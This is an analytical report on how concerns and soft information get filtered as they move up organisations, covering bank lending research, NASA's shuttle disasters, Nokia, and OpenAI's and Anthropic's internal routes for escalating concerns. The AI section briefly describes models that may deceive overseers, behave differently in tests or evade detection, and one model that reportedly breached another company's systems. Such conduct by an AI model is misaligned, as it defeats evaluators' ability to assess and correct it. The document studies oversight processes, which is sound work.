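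After gaining a layer, a branch lent 9.9 percent less to these borrowers. It served 4.5 percent fewer of them, and the average loan was 5.4 percent smaller. On average, 42 of every 1,000 rupees lent were more than 60 days late within a year, and an extra layer added about 14 rupees to that. Returns fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 7 percent. Skrastins and Vig also compared only branches in the same district, to allow for local booms and slumps. In that comparison, the increase in late payment shrank to about 9 rupees per 1,000, and the drop in the number of borrowers could have been due to chance.

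Lending fell and repayment got worse, which suggests that the branches had become worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. If the new managers had only been stricter, lending and defaults should both have fallen, and if they had only been laxer, both should have risen.

Skrastins and Vig found no sign that the branches were declining in the six months before the change, which makes it less likely that they were simply due for a decline after two strong years. They also report that the arrival of new managers doesn't explain the results. The damage was smaller for borrowers who already had a record with the bank, about whom the bank had less left to learn.

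The researchers never saw managers' opinions of borrowers, so they had to infer the loss of soft information from its effects. One of their tests uses the spread of loan sizes. Suppose two people have the same income and collateral, but only one is careful with money. A manager who knows them will lend more to the careful one, while a manager who has only the paperwork will lend them the same amount. After a branch gained a layer, the gap between its larger and smaller loans (the interquartile range) narrowed by about 12 percent. This is weak evidence by itself, because the gap would also narrow if managers stopped favouring their relatives. But less favouritism should have improved repayment, and repayment got worse.

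For large loans, by contrast, the change moved the decision closer to the borrower. A branch with a more senior manager could approve loans that it previously had to send to a regional office, which was about 130 kilometres away on average for the smallest branches. The branch became 3.3 percentage points more likely to make a large loan in any given quarter, an increase of about a fifth. Some of this increase may reflect speed. Branches took about 10 days to process a loan, while outside approval took around two months because the bank sent its files by post.

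Within the branch, the gains on large loans didn't make up for the losses on small ones. The bank as a whole may still have benefited, because its regional offices had fewer applications to handle and could spend the time on other work. Its profits rose over the period, but Skrastins and Vig had no similar bank to compare it with and don't claim to know whether the reorganisation benefited the bank overall.

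The Indian and Argentine results seem to conflict a little. In Argentina, having a superior in the same branch seemed to do no harm, while in India adding one made lending worse. The two studies measured different things, and Argentine companies with audited accounts aren't much like the Indian borrowers, whose loans averaged $1,300. Still, putting the boss in the same branch doesn't look like a complete remedy.

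### A signature on the rating

A reform at a Chinese bank changed loan officers' responsibility more than it changed the layers above them. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied a large state-owned bank that rated borrowers from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). Until 2002, groups of loan officers produced the ratings and no individual answered for them. After China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, the bank prepared for foreign competition by making one officer sign each rating, and it could hold that officer liable for bad loans that resulted from an inaccurate rating. Qian and colleagues describe the reform as decentralisation, but a committee chaired by the branch president still made the final decision on loans.

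They compared 3,665 loans from before the reform with 33,996 from after it. The share that borrowers repaid in full and on time varied with the rating as follows:

| Rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 58% | 53% | 49% | 47% | 56% | 62% |
| After the reform | 73% | 80% | 86% | 92% | 95% | 100% |

Before the reform, a borrower with a rating of 6 was less likely to repay than one with a 3. Afterwards, repayment improved with every step up in rating. The economy did better in the later years, which probably explains part of the general rise in repayment, but a better economy alone wouldn't make higher-rated borrowers more likely to repay than lower-rated ones. Among borrowers with similar finances, moving up one step made no difference to the chance of full repayment before the reform, but raised it by 2.5 percentage points afterwards.

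The bank also began to use the ratings. Before the reform, a borrower's rating had no clear effect on the interest rate. Afterward, a borrower rated four steps higher paid a rate about 0.3 standard deviations lower, other things equal.

Qian and colleagues used interest rates to check whether the bank had learned more about its borrowers after the reform or had only started writing down what it already knew. The rates should reflect whatever the bank knew, recorded or not. Before the reform, they barely predicted who would default. Afterwards they did, so the bank as a whole had probably learned more. The check can't rule out that some officers had known all along which borrowers were risky and never told the committee, because that knowledge wouldn't have affected the rates.

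After the reform, officers had reason to care about accuracy. Among 299 officers, those whose borrowers' repayment record was one standard deviation (20 percentage points) better were about 23 percentage points more likely to be promoted.

The same study has better evidence on familiarity than the Argentine one. For 2,597 loans after the reform, Qian and colleagues knew how long the loan officer and the branch president had worked together, which was 1.7 years on average. A four-step better rating lowered the interest rate by 0.34 standard deviations when the pair had worked together for that average time, and by 0.52 when they had worked together for 3.1 years. The ratings also predicted repayment better when the pair had worked together longer. The officer's own experience and past record made no such difference, which suggests that the relationship mattered more than the officer's skill.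 But the pairings weren't random. Presidents may have kept officers they found reliable for reasons that weren't recorded, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this kind of explanation.

### Paying for volume, and moving officers around

Having to sign for a loan makes an officer careful only if he suffers some consequence when it goes bad. At a large American commercial bank, small-business loan officers worked under a pay scheme that rewarded the volume of loans they made and had little penalty for bad ones. According to a summary by Qian and colleagues, Agarwal and Ben-David's *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* found that such pay led officers to make more loans and to approve riskier ones. An earlier paper, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards*, traces the problem to the bank's dependence on information that it can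 neither observe nor verify. An officer who earns more by approving a loan can talk himself into a good opinion of the borrower, and head office has no way of checking. An organisation can therefore distort soft information as it is collected, even without adding layers of hierarchy.

Officers also have reasons to keep quiet about bad news, since reporting that a borrower is in trouble may mean admitting that they misjudged the borrower or failed to keep watch. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, examined the internal reports of an Argentine bank that routinely reassigned its loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected a reassignment, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news about borrowers' prospects of repaying.

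Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this to the successor, who will review the same borrowers and has no reason to cover for the previous officer. Officers' careers suffer less when they report a problem themselves than when a successor exposes it. Unlike Stein's discouraged managers, who never gather the information, these officers apparently had it and were waiting to see whether they would need to share it.

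Rotation seems to work less well when the information is soft. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) point out that it disciplines an officer only if the bank can later establish who was at fault. Suppose a loan goes bad a few months after a handover. If the file contains hard evidence that the borrower was already struggling, the bank can blame the first officer. If the officers relied only on impressions, the first can say that his successor neglected a sound borrower, and the successor can say that he inherited a bad one, so neither has much reason to work hard on loans that span the handover. Using data on individual loans, Bhowal and colleagues found that rotation could make performance worse where lending depended on soft information. Rotation also ends the officer's acquaintance with the borrower, the source of much of his soft information.

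The two rotation studies can be reconciled. Officers hurry to report a missed payment or a falling order book before a successor can expose it, but a successor can't expose an uneasy feeling that the previous officer never mentioned.

### The case against leaving it to the branch

Local managers don't always use their knowledge to make better loans, so a bank may not lose by taking decisions away from them. Skrastins and Vig compared Indian states using a Transparency International survey of people who had used banking services. The share who had paid a bribe ranged from 1.2 percent in West Bengal to 39.2 percent in Bihar, and most of the bribes were to secure a loan.

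An extra layer of management increased late payment most in the states with the least bribery. The study estimates that it would raise late payment by 2.8 percentage points in a state with no bribery, and that this effect shrinks by about 0.9 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who paid bribes. The effect would disappear at a bribery rate of about 31 percent, and above that an extra layer would improve repayment. Where bribery is common, managers benefit much more from their discretion than the bank does, and closer supervision seems to be worth the information lost.

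Discretion can also serve a bank's interests at its customers' expense. Canales and Nanda (2012), in *A Darker Side to Decentralized Banks*, studied market power and credit rationing in lending to small and medium-sized firms. As Skrastins and Vig summarise the result, banks that give their branches less discretion respond less to local competition. A branch manager with discretion can offer borrowers more when a rival opens nearby, but can also ration credit to firms that have nowhere else to go. Knowing the local market well makes this rationing easier, so better use of local information doesn't necessarily help borrowers.

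Honest officers with no such motives can still misread what they see, as the busy credit-union officers did in the study by Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman. The mistake there lay in the original judgment, so nothing had been lost between levels. The loans might have been better if a distant superior had discounted those officers' opinions. But a file doesn't record whether an opinion came from a tired officer on a Friday afternoon, and the superior would have needed to know that to discount the right ones.

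This also complicates the Argentine result. Senior officers gave the grades almost no weight, which may have been a waste of good information or a sensible response to poor grades. The later defaults don't show which, because the economic collapse distorted them.

### What holds for lending

None of these studies traces the whole sequence from an officer's judgment, through a layer of management that discounts it, to a worse loan. Liberti and Mian observed the judgment and how senior officers used it, but found no difference in how the loans turned out. Skrastins and Vig found that loans got worse after a branch gained a layer, but could not see what anyone had thought of the borrowers. Qian and colleagues had data on both opinions and outcomes, from a bank that had changed who was responsible for the ratings. Combining these results into one account is reasonable, but it is an inference,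 and each part rests on a single bank.

The findings are also getting old, since the Argentine, Indian and Chinese loans date from 1998 to 2006. An officer today could discuss a borrower with a distant superior in a ten-minute video call. That might restore some of the familiarity that seemed to help in China, or it might only deliver the same short summary faster.

With those limits, the evidence supports fairly modest conclusions about lending. Distant decision-makers tend to rely on a borrower's accounts more than on the loan officer's opinion. An extra layer of management can make small loans worse, at least where bribery is uncommon. Officers' ratings are more useful when the officers answer for them personally and have worked for some time with the person who decides. Whether a bank should leave more decisions to its branches depends on how honest and careful its officers are, and on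 what it pays them to do.

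## How does bad news change on its way up other organisations?

The bank studies may understate how much of a safety concern gets lost on the way up. A safety concern is nearly always unwelcome to somebody, whereas a loan officer's opinion of a borrower may be good, which helps the bank make a loan. Psychologists have studied what people do with unwelcome news, and official inquiries have traced in detail how engineers' warnings at NASA failed to stop two disasters.

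### Reluctance to pass on bad news

Psychologists call people's reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term in 1970 after running an experiment. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed it to exclude the obvious reasons for keeping quiet, such as fear of punishment or an existing relationship with the recipient. People waiting to take part in a study learned that another participant had to ring home about some very good or very bad news. They were more likely to tell the other participant which kind it was if it was good.

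People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left apparently lost postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt for people to find, read and send on. When the message was important, people sent on fewer of the cards with bad news than of those with good news, except in Madrid. When it was unimportant, they sent on both kinds equally often. This is discouraging for safety, because important bad news is what an organisation most needs to hear.

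People who withhold bad news may be protecting the recipient as well as themselves. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them face to face, by text or by email. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a wish to look good. If so, an anonymous reporting form, which protects the messenger's reputation, would remove only part of the reluctance.

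*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews earlier research that found subordinates play down negative information when they report to superiors. They seem to do this most when they want promotion or don't trust their supervisor, though the evidence on that is inconsistent.

### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and 34 had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. The most common issues were the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, mentioned by 37.5 percent of interviewees, and problems with how the organisation worked, mentioned by 35 percent. One man at a not-for-profit organisation said that staff generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process.

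When asked why they kept quiet, 30 percent of respondents said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" and 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship. Twenty-five percent thought speaking up would change nothing, 22.5 percent feared punishment, and 20 percent worried about harming or embarrassing somebody else. Milliken and colleagues think people fear the label because coworkers stop trusting a known troublemaker and leave her out of discussions, and she can't do her job well without their cooperation. A safety researcher who needs a product team's help to get access to a model could lose that help, even if nobody ever threatened to fire her.

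Most of these concerns weren't tacit, because the employees could say what was wrong. Of the 34, 26 indicated that their colleagues also knew about the problem and were uneasy about raising it. Everyone at one level of an organisation may know about a problem that nobody at the level above has heard of.

The 40 participants were part-time MBA students at one university who volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking to superiors. They were fairly young and answered from memory. The 85 percent who had kept quiet include anyone who did so even once, so the figure doesn't measure what share of concerns employees withhold.

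People may also keep quiet without having had a bad experience with their boss. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used interviews at a large corporation and then surveys to study employees' taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. It identified five, which helped to predict silence at work even after allowing for other explanations. They include the beliefs that whoever created a process will take offence at suggestions for changing it, that employees shouldn't go over their boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms a career. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as saying that people sometimes experience this reluctance less as fear than as "a sense of inappropriateness".

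The remaining belief is that people need solid data or a solution before they speak up, as the consultancy Agility Visual explains in *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”*. This belief would stop most tacit concerns, because a researcher who holds it will drop her worry before any manager can ask for proof.

It is less clear how well the beliefs predict what people do. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) tested this with 1,032 employees, and only two of the tests that used supervisors' reports of who spoke up gave statistically significant results. Supervisors may be poor judges, though, because they can't report what they didn't hear.

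Employees seem more willing to speak up when their boss is approachable. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies that linked employees' silence to a feeling of powerlessness, and the link was weaker when their supervisor was open to hearing from them. But employees also watch people further up. Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people at a large technology company, who mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses, according to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*. So an approachable team lead might not be enough if staff have seen an executive lose her temper at bad news.

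### What middle managers pass on

Theorists disagree about whether middle managers pass on more or less of other people's information when there are more levels above them. Some economists predict that they will pass on more, because they can rely on their superiors to catch their mistakes. Organisational psychologists expect them to pass on less, because they fear criticism or feel that they have no control over what happens next. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) tested these predictions at a consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees.

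The company had invited its staff to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager judged whether each idea was useful locally, across the whole division, both or neither. Middle managers handled local ideas themselves and sent ideas for the whole division to their superiors. Across 9,765 proposals, managers in more hierarchical divisions sent fewer ideas up. One additional manager at a division's second-highest level was associated with about 10 percent fewer ideas being sent up. Hierarchy had no visible effect on the ideas that managers could handle locally, so managers in more hierarchical divisions weren't simply harder to please.

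This evidence is weaker than the number of proposals makes it seem, because Reitzig and Maciejovsky measured hierarchy by division and there were only three main divisions. They allowed for differences in size and in the managers, and argued against several other explanations, but three divisions can easily differ in ways that nobody measured.

They also ran an experiment with 60 students. In each round, a student looked at ten ideas, half of them worth pursuing, and chose which to send to a simulated superior. Sometimes a second superior sat above the first. Students earned more when the organisation made fewer mistakes. One group was fined 400 units of play money for sending up a bad idea, to imitate fear of criticism. Another group paid 200 for every idea sent up, good or bad, to imitate the trouble of answering a superior's questions.

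Adding a second superior made little difference to the students who faced the fine or to a group with no extra costs, but it led the students who paid a fee for each idea to send up about two fewer per round. Reitzig and Maciejovsky conclude that lack of control matters far more than fear, but their conclusion depends on whether a fee is a good stand-in for lack of control. The experiment shows that a small, certain cost can put people off more than the risk of a larger penalty.

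The work of handling follow-up questions seems likely to discourage reporting in AI labs too, though a manager might take more trouble over a warning than over an idea for better packaging. A team lead who forwards a researcher's vague concern may spend the next week fielding questions that neither of them can answer. He could decide to leave the concern out of his report to avoid this, even if he isn't afraid of anyone.

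### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rockets, had warned NASA about the rings the night before the launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, questioned many of the people who had handled the warning.

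On the afternoon before the launch, the engineers learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past some of the O-rings. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had bench test results that showed why cold mattered. At 100°F, a squeezed ring stayed in contact with the metal when the gap around it widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

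But Boisjoly couldn't say how likely the joint was to fail at the temperature expected for the launch. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with their past experience. The flight record was ambiguous too, because gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly considered the colder flight much worse, partly because it left much blacker soot, but this was an expert's reading of physical evidence and hard to convey on a conference call.

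Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, replied that this amounted to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that the data didn't support it. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching, over the engineers' objections.

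Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and they couldn't. The missing data would normally have stopped the launch, but it let the launch go ahead once the burden of proof was reversed. An AI lab's release committee also chooses, at least implicitly, who has to prove their case. An unproved concern can delay a release if the launch team has to show that the model is safe, but counts for little if the researcher has to show that it is dangerous.

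The dispute never reached the officials responsible for the launch. NASA's review process had four levels, with the contractors at Level IV and Marshall's project managers at Level III. The officials at Levels I and II didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. They also didn't know that the joint had been under a formal launch constraint since the previous summer, which Mulloy had waived for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of paperwork from the readiness reviews.

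Two Marshall managers had understood the engineers' first call that evening differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed examination. He confirmed to the Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

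The warning therefore failed in two ways. On the second call, Boisjoly had only soft information to meet a demand for hard proof. Reinartz then didn't tell Aldrich that the contractor's engineers objected to launching in such cold. Their objection was easy to state, and Aldrich wouldn't have needed Boisjoly's knowledge of O-rings to see that it mattered.

Before that night, years of successful flights had made the damage seem ordinary. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring problems. The Commission disagreed, but it also found that managers at his level believed there was ample margin to fly with some erosion of the rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance", which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises as people gradually coming to define an anomaly as normal. Managers in this position no longer think of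 the news as bad, so they aren't hiding it.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight* recounts that engineers noticed the strike on film the next morning. Foam had hit shuttles before, but a case study by NASA (2011) notes that no one had seen such a large strike so late in the ascent. The damaged wing let in hot gas on re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

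During Columbia's 16-day flight, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing from military equipment. Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the launch film, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale to look into it. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the damage assessment, also asked for pictures. Senior managers asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found nobody who would claim one, and cancelled the request to the military. Because Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, managers concluded that the matter wasn't urgent.

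The engineers couldn't show that they needed the pictures, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He later said he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads, which matches one of the beliefs that Detert and Edmondson found.

The assessment team meanwhile estimated the damage with a computer model based on tests with much smaller pieces of foam. The team wrote in the title of one slide that the test data indicated "conservatism", implying that the estimates probably erred on the safe side. On the last line, in smaller type, they wrote that the real strike was far outside the range of the tests. They gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, later criticised the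 slide for burying its most important fact.

The mission's managers heard an even shorter version in a spoken summary. According to NASA training slides on the case, the team's assessment cited high uncertainty but still indicated "no safety of flight issue". The managers heard that conclusion without most of the doubt. Expressing the doubt as a number hadn't preserved it, because the number was easy to leave out.

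Engineers also weakened the message. They had written the reassuring title themselves. After the briefing, Rocha and a colleague still worried that an overheated tyre might explode during the descent, but according to NASA their emails about it were so equivocal that they confused the recipients.

Their superiors were also under pressure to keep to schedule. NASA had promised to launch a part of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked whether there was undue pressure to meet it, several senior managers firmly said no, but employees said that the pressure was considerable and that some of them had begun to worry about safety. The board concluded that the evidence supported the employees. It also reported that when foam came off the same part of the tank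 on a flight in October 2002, managers classed it as an "action" rather than under the more serious category of in-flight anomaly. It was the first time they had not classed foam loss from that area as an anomaly. Anyone who later looked only at the category would have thought the problem less serious than it was.

NASA has since created formal procedures for dissent.

### Fear at Nokia

Nokia lost most of its mobile phone market after Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016) draws on 76 interviews with Nokia's managers and engineers and with outside experts. Vuori and Huy concluded that top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed for new phones quickly. Middle managers feared the top managers, so they kept quiet about delays or gave optimistic accounts of what Nokia's software could do. Top managers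 then made plans that relied on software that wasn't ready.

At Nokia, middle managers filtered the bad news to protect themselves. The information was fairly concrete, since a software team usually knows when it is behind schedule, so the case is better evidence about fear than about the difficulty of expressing a tacit concern. The interviews also took place after Nokia's decline, when fear was a convincing explanation, and managers at more successful phone companies may have been just as frightened.

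### The warnings that came to nothing

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias also affects the shuttle inquiries. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Rogers Commission held that managers had failed to prevent a "predictable accident". Boisjoly had been less certain beforehand. He testified that some test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions.

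Investigators also begin with an accident and look back for warnings. No commission investigates a launch that went well despite an engineer's objections, so nobody counts how often such objections turn out to be mistaken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers object strongly to 20 of 100 launches, and that one of those 20 ends in disaster while the other 99 launches go well. The inquiry will find that a manager ignored a clear warning, even though 19 of the 20 warnings the manager received were followed by successful launches.

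That wouldn't necessarily excuse her. In this example, an objection raises the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. If a delay would prevent the disaster and do less than a twentieth as much harm, she should delay every time, even though most of the delays will prove unnecessary. A fair test of a past decision is therefore whether the precaution's burden was small compared with the danger as people understood it then. Challenger's engineers wanted to wait for warmer weather, and Columbia's wanted photographs. Both requests look reasonable by this test, though a manager who received many such requests might have found their combined burden too great.

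Hindsight affects some of the evidence more than the rest. Aldrich would have been just as uninformed about Thiokol's objections if Challenger had landed safely. The Commission thought NASA would very probably not have launched if the decision-makers had known all the facts, but this is more open to doubt because nobody can test it. The conflicting accounts of the first call are also more open to doubt, because the men who gave them already knew that seven people had died.

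The workplace studies don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't select their subjects after a disaster, but they didn't find out whether the concerns that employees withheld were justified. To learn how many good warnings an organisation loses, and how many bad ones it rightly ignores, researchers would have to record each concern when an employee first has it and check later whether it was correct. None of the studies here did that, and the employees who keep quiet are the hardest to include.

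## Which routes can a safety concern take inside an AI lab?

Stanley Reinartz could keep Thiokol's objections from the officials responsible for Challenger's launch because those objections had to go through him. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both set up ways for an employee to get around a manager in his position, and laws in California and the European Union required some of them. These routes differ in what an employee has to believe or be able to show. A researcher who merely finds a model odd has fewer routes, and is promised less, than one who suspects that her company has broken a rule.

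The companies' documents describe what should happen. They are weak evidence of what does happen, since a busy manager may never have read them.

### The ordinary route at OpenAI

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that safety concerns are often best discussed in the normal course of research, product development and launches, because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor". Economists would call information that depends on context in this way soft information. Managers have a duty to listen and to escalate problems promptly. Staff don't have to produce a particular kind of evidence at this stage, so our researcher can show her team lead the transcripts.

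At OpenAI, formal decisions about a model go through the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Only the directors can overrule the executives, and they are much further from the people who ran the tests than the advisory group, which weighs the technical evidence.

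OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, describes the evidence OpenAI considers before a release. Staff run evaluations that approximate the real risks and compare the scores with thresholds they chose beforehand. They also consider tests by human experts, outside evaluations and doubts about the evaluations' methods. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI consults internal experts, among others, which leaves some room for tacit concerns, but a researcher has no assurance of being consulted.

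The framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the first tier deceives people only in narrow tests that heavily prompt it to do so. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. Our researcher thinks her model describes its mistakes differently depending on whom it is talking to. Nobody prompted it to do this, but she doesn't know whether it could reliably evade detection, so her observation falls between the first two tiers. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and they may change.

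Another OpenAI practice should help her more. The company says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This would spare a researcher the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced. She would only have to persuade the advisory group that the tests can't show the model to be below the threshold. "I think the model has learned to recognise our tests" is a claim of that sort. But OpenAI says it has done this out of caution, and doesn't promise to do it every time.

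It has also become less clear who brings the evidence together. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a dedicated Preparedness team combine research, evaluations and forecasts in regular reports to the advisory group. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denies disbanding it and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A concern about biological weapons therefore has an obvious owner, but a concern about a model that talks strangely about its own errors fits none of the three subjects and may depend on how much time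 Jain has.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the company was still using the existing version, under which it gave its Astra model the highest rating for cybersecurity risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

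The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026. A director who hears about a concern may therefore also answer to investors for the cost of a delay.

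### Going around a manager at OpenAI

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, third parties or society. Its examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, gaps in testing, and risks that emerge as models become more capable. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken rule or be backed by numbers. Our researcher's worry about the odd transcripts qualifies if she thinks the behaviour could lead to harm.

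OpenAI asks staff to escalate a concern when discussion isn't addressing it and it needs more attention, though they may escalate at any time. They can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, according to a note published with the policy (OpenAI, 2026).

At OpenAI, Compliance treats safety concerns differently from misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or a deliberate breach of safety policy. For misconduct, investigators collect documents and interview people. OpenAI aims to acknowledge those reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30. For a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that they are or have, or take the concern to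 senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says isn't a formal investigation.

So the reviewers examine how the company made its decision more than whether the model is dangerous. This would have caught Reinartz's omission at NASA, but it would help our researcher less. If the advisory group saw the benchmark scores and a line about reservations among staff, Compliance might reasonably find that the group had enough information, because the file wouldn't include what she couldn't put into words.

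OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report of misconduct that is "too vague", but gives no such warning about safety concerns. It also asks staff to pause when they disagree with a decision. It explains in the policy that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong if people made the decision with good intent, sound reasoning and proper debate. This is fair advice, but it may be enough to silence someone who already believes she needs solid data before she speaks, as many of the employees Detert and Edmondson studied did.

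The protection is as broad as the definition. An employee acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, even if she is mistaken. She loses protection only if she knows her report is false or misleading. OpenAI bans obvious retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, and subtler kinds, such as isolating someone. The ban doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee whose rating drops after she reports a concern may find it hard to tell whether the drop is retaliation or honest feedback. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's firings that autumn showed the risks of self-policing.

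Anonymity is less useful for a tacit concern than for most others. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone. But if only one person has spent a month reading a particular model's transcripts, the content of her report will identify her anyway. An anonymous report also loses the advantage of familiarity that Qian and colleagues found at the Chinese bank. Compliance can ask an anonymous reporter questions through the line, but it can't tell whether she is someone who rarely complains.

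Employees may also report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. The company's list of outside authorities doesn't include journalists. Its confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

### Two routes at Anthropic

Anthropic has one process for judging how dangerous its models are and another for complaints that it has broken its own rules. Both come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose last known update was in July 2026.

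Under that policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it and colleagues comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

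The board and the Trust therefore usually hear about a decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

Sending the feedback along with the report can help preserve soft information, because a researcher's comment may then reach directors in her own words instead of in somebody's summary. The policy doesn't specify whether comments are sent in full. The experts' main evidence is evaluations of a model's capabilities and behaviour, along with an account of the safeguards. Commenters are meant to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. A researcher who distrusts a test because the model seems to recognise it can easily say so, but general unease is harder to fit in, although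 no rule excludes it.

An employee can comment on what a report leaves out only if she can see the report. Until July, Anthropic promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. This is a reasonable security measure, but fewer people can now notice when an important detail is missing.

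Staff who think Anthropic may have broken the policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, staff must be able to take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect the reporter from retaliation. It also updates the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it found unjustified, so directors can notice if investigators are rejecting nearly all of them.

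Anthropic's log of changes to the policy records that in March 2026 the company published a new way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help people who aren't sure whether anyone broke a rule, but it does much less for people who are worried even though they're sure nobody did.

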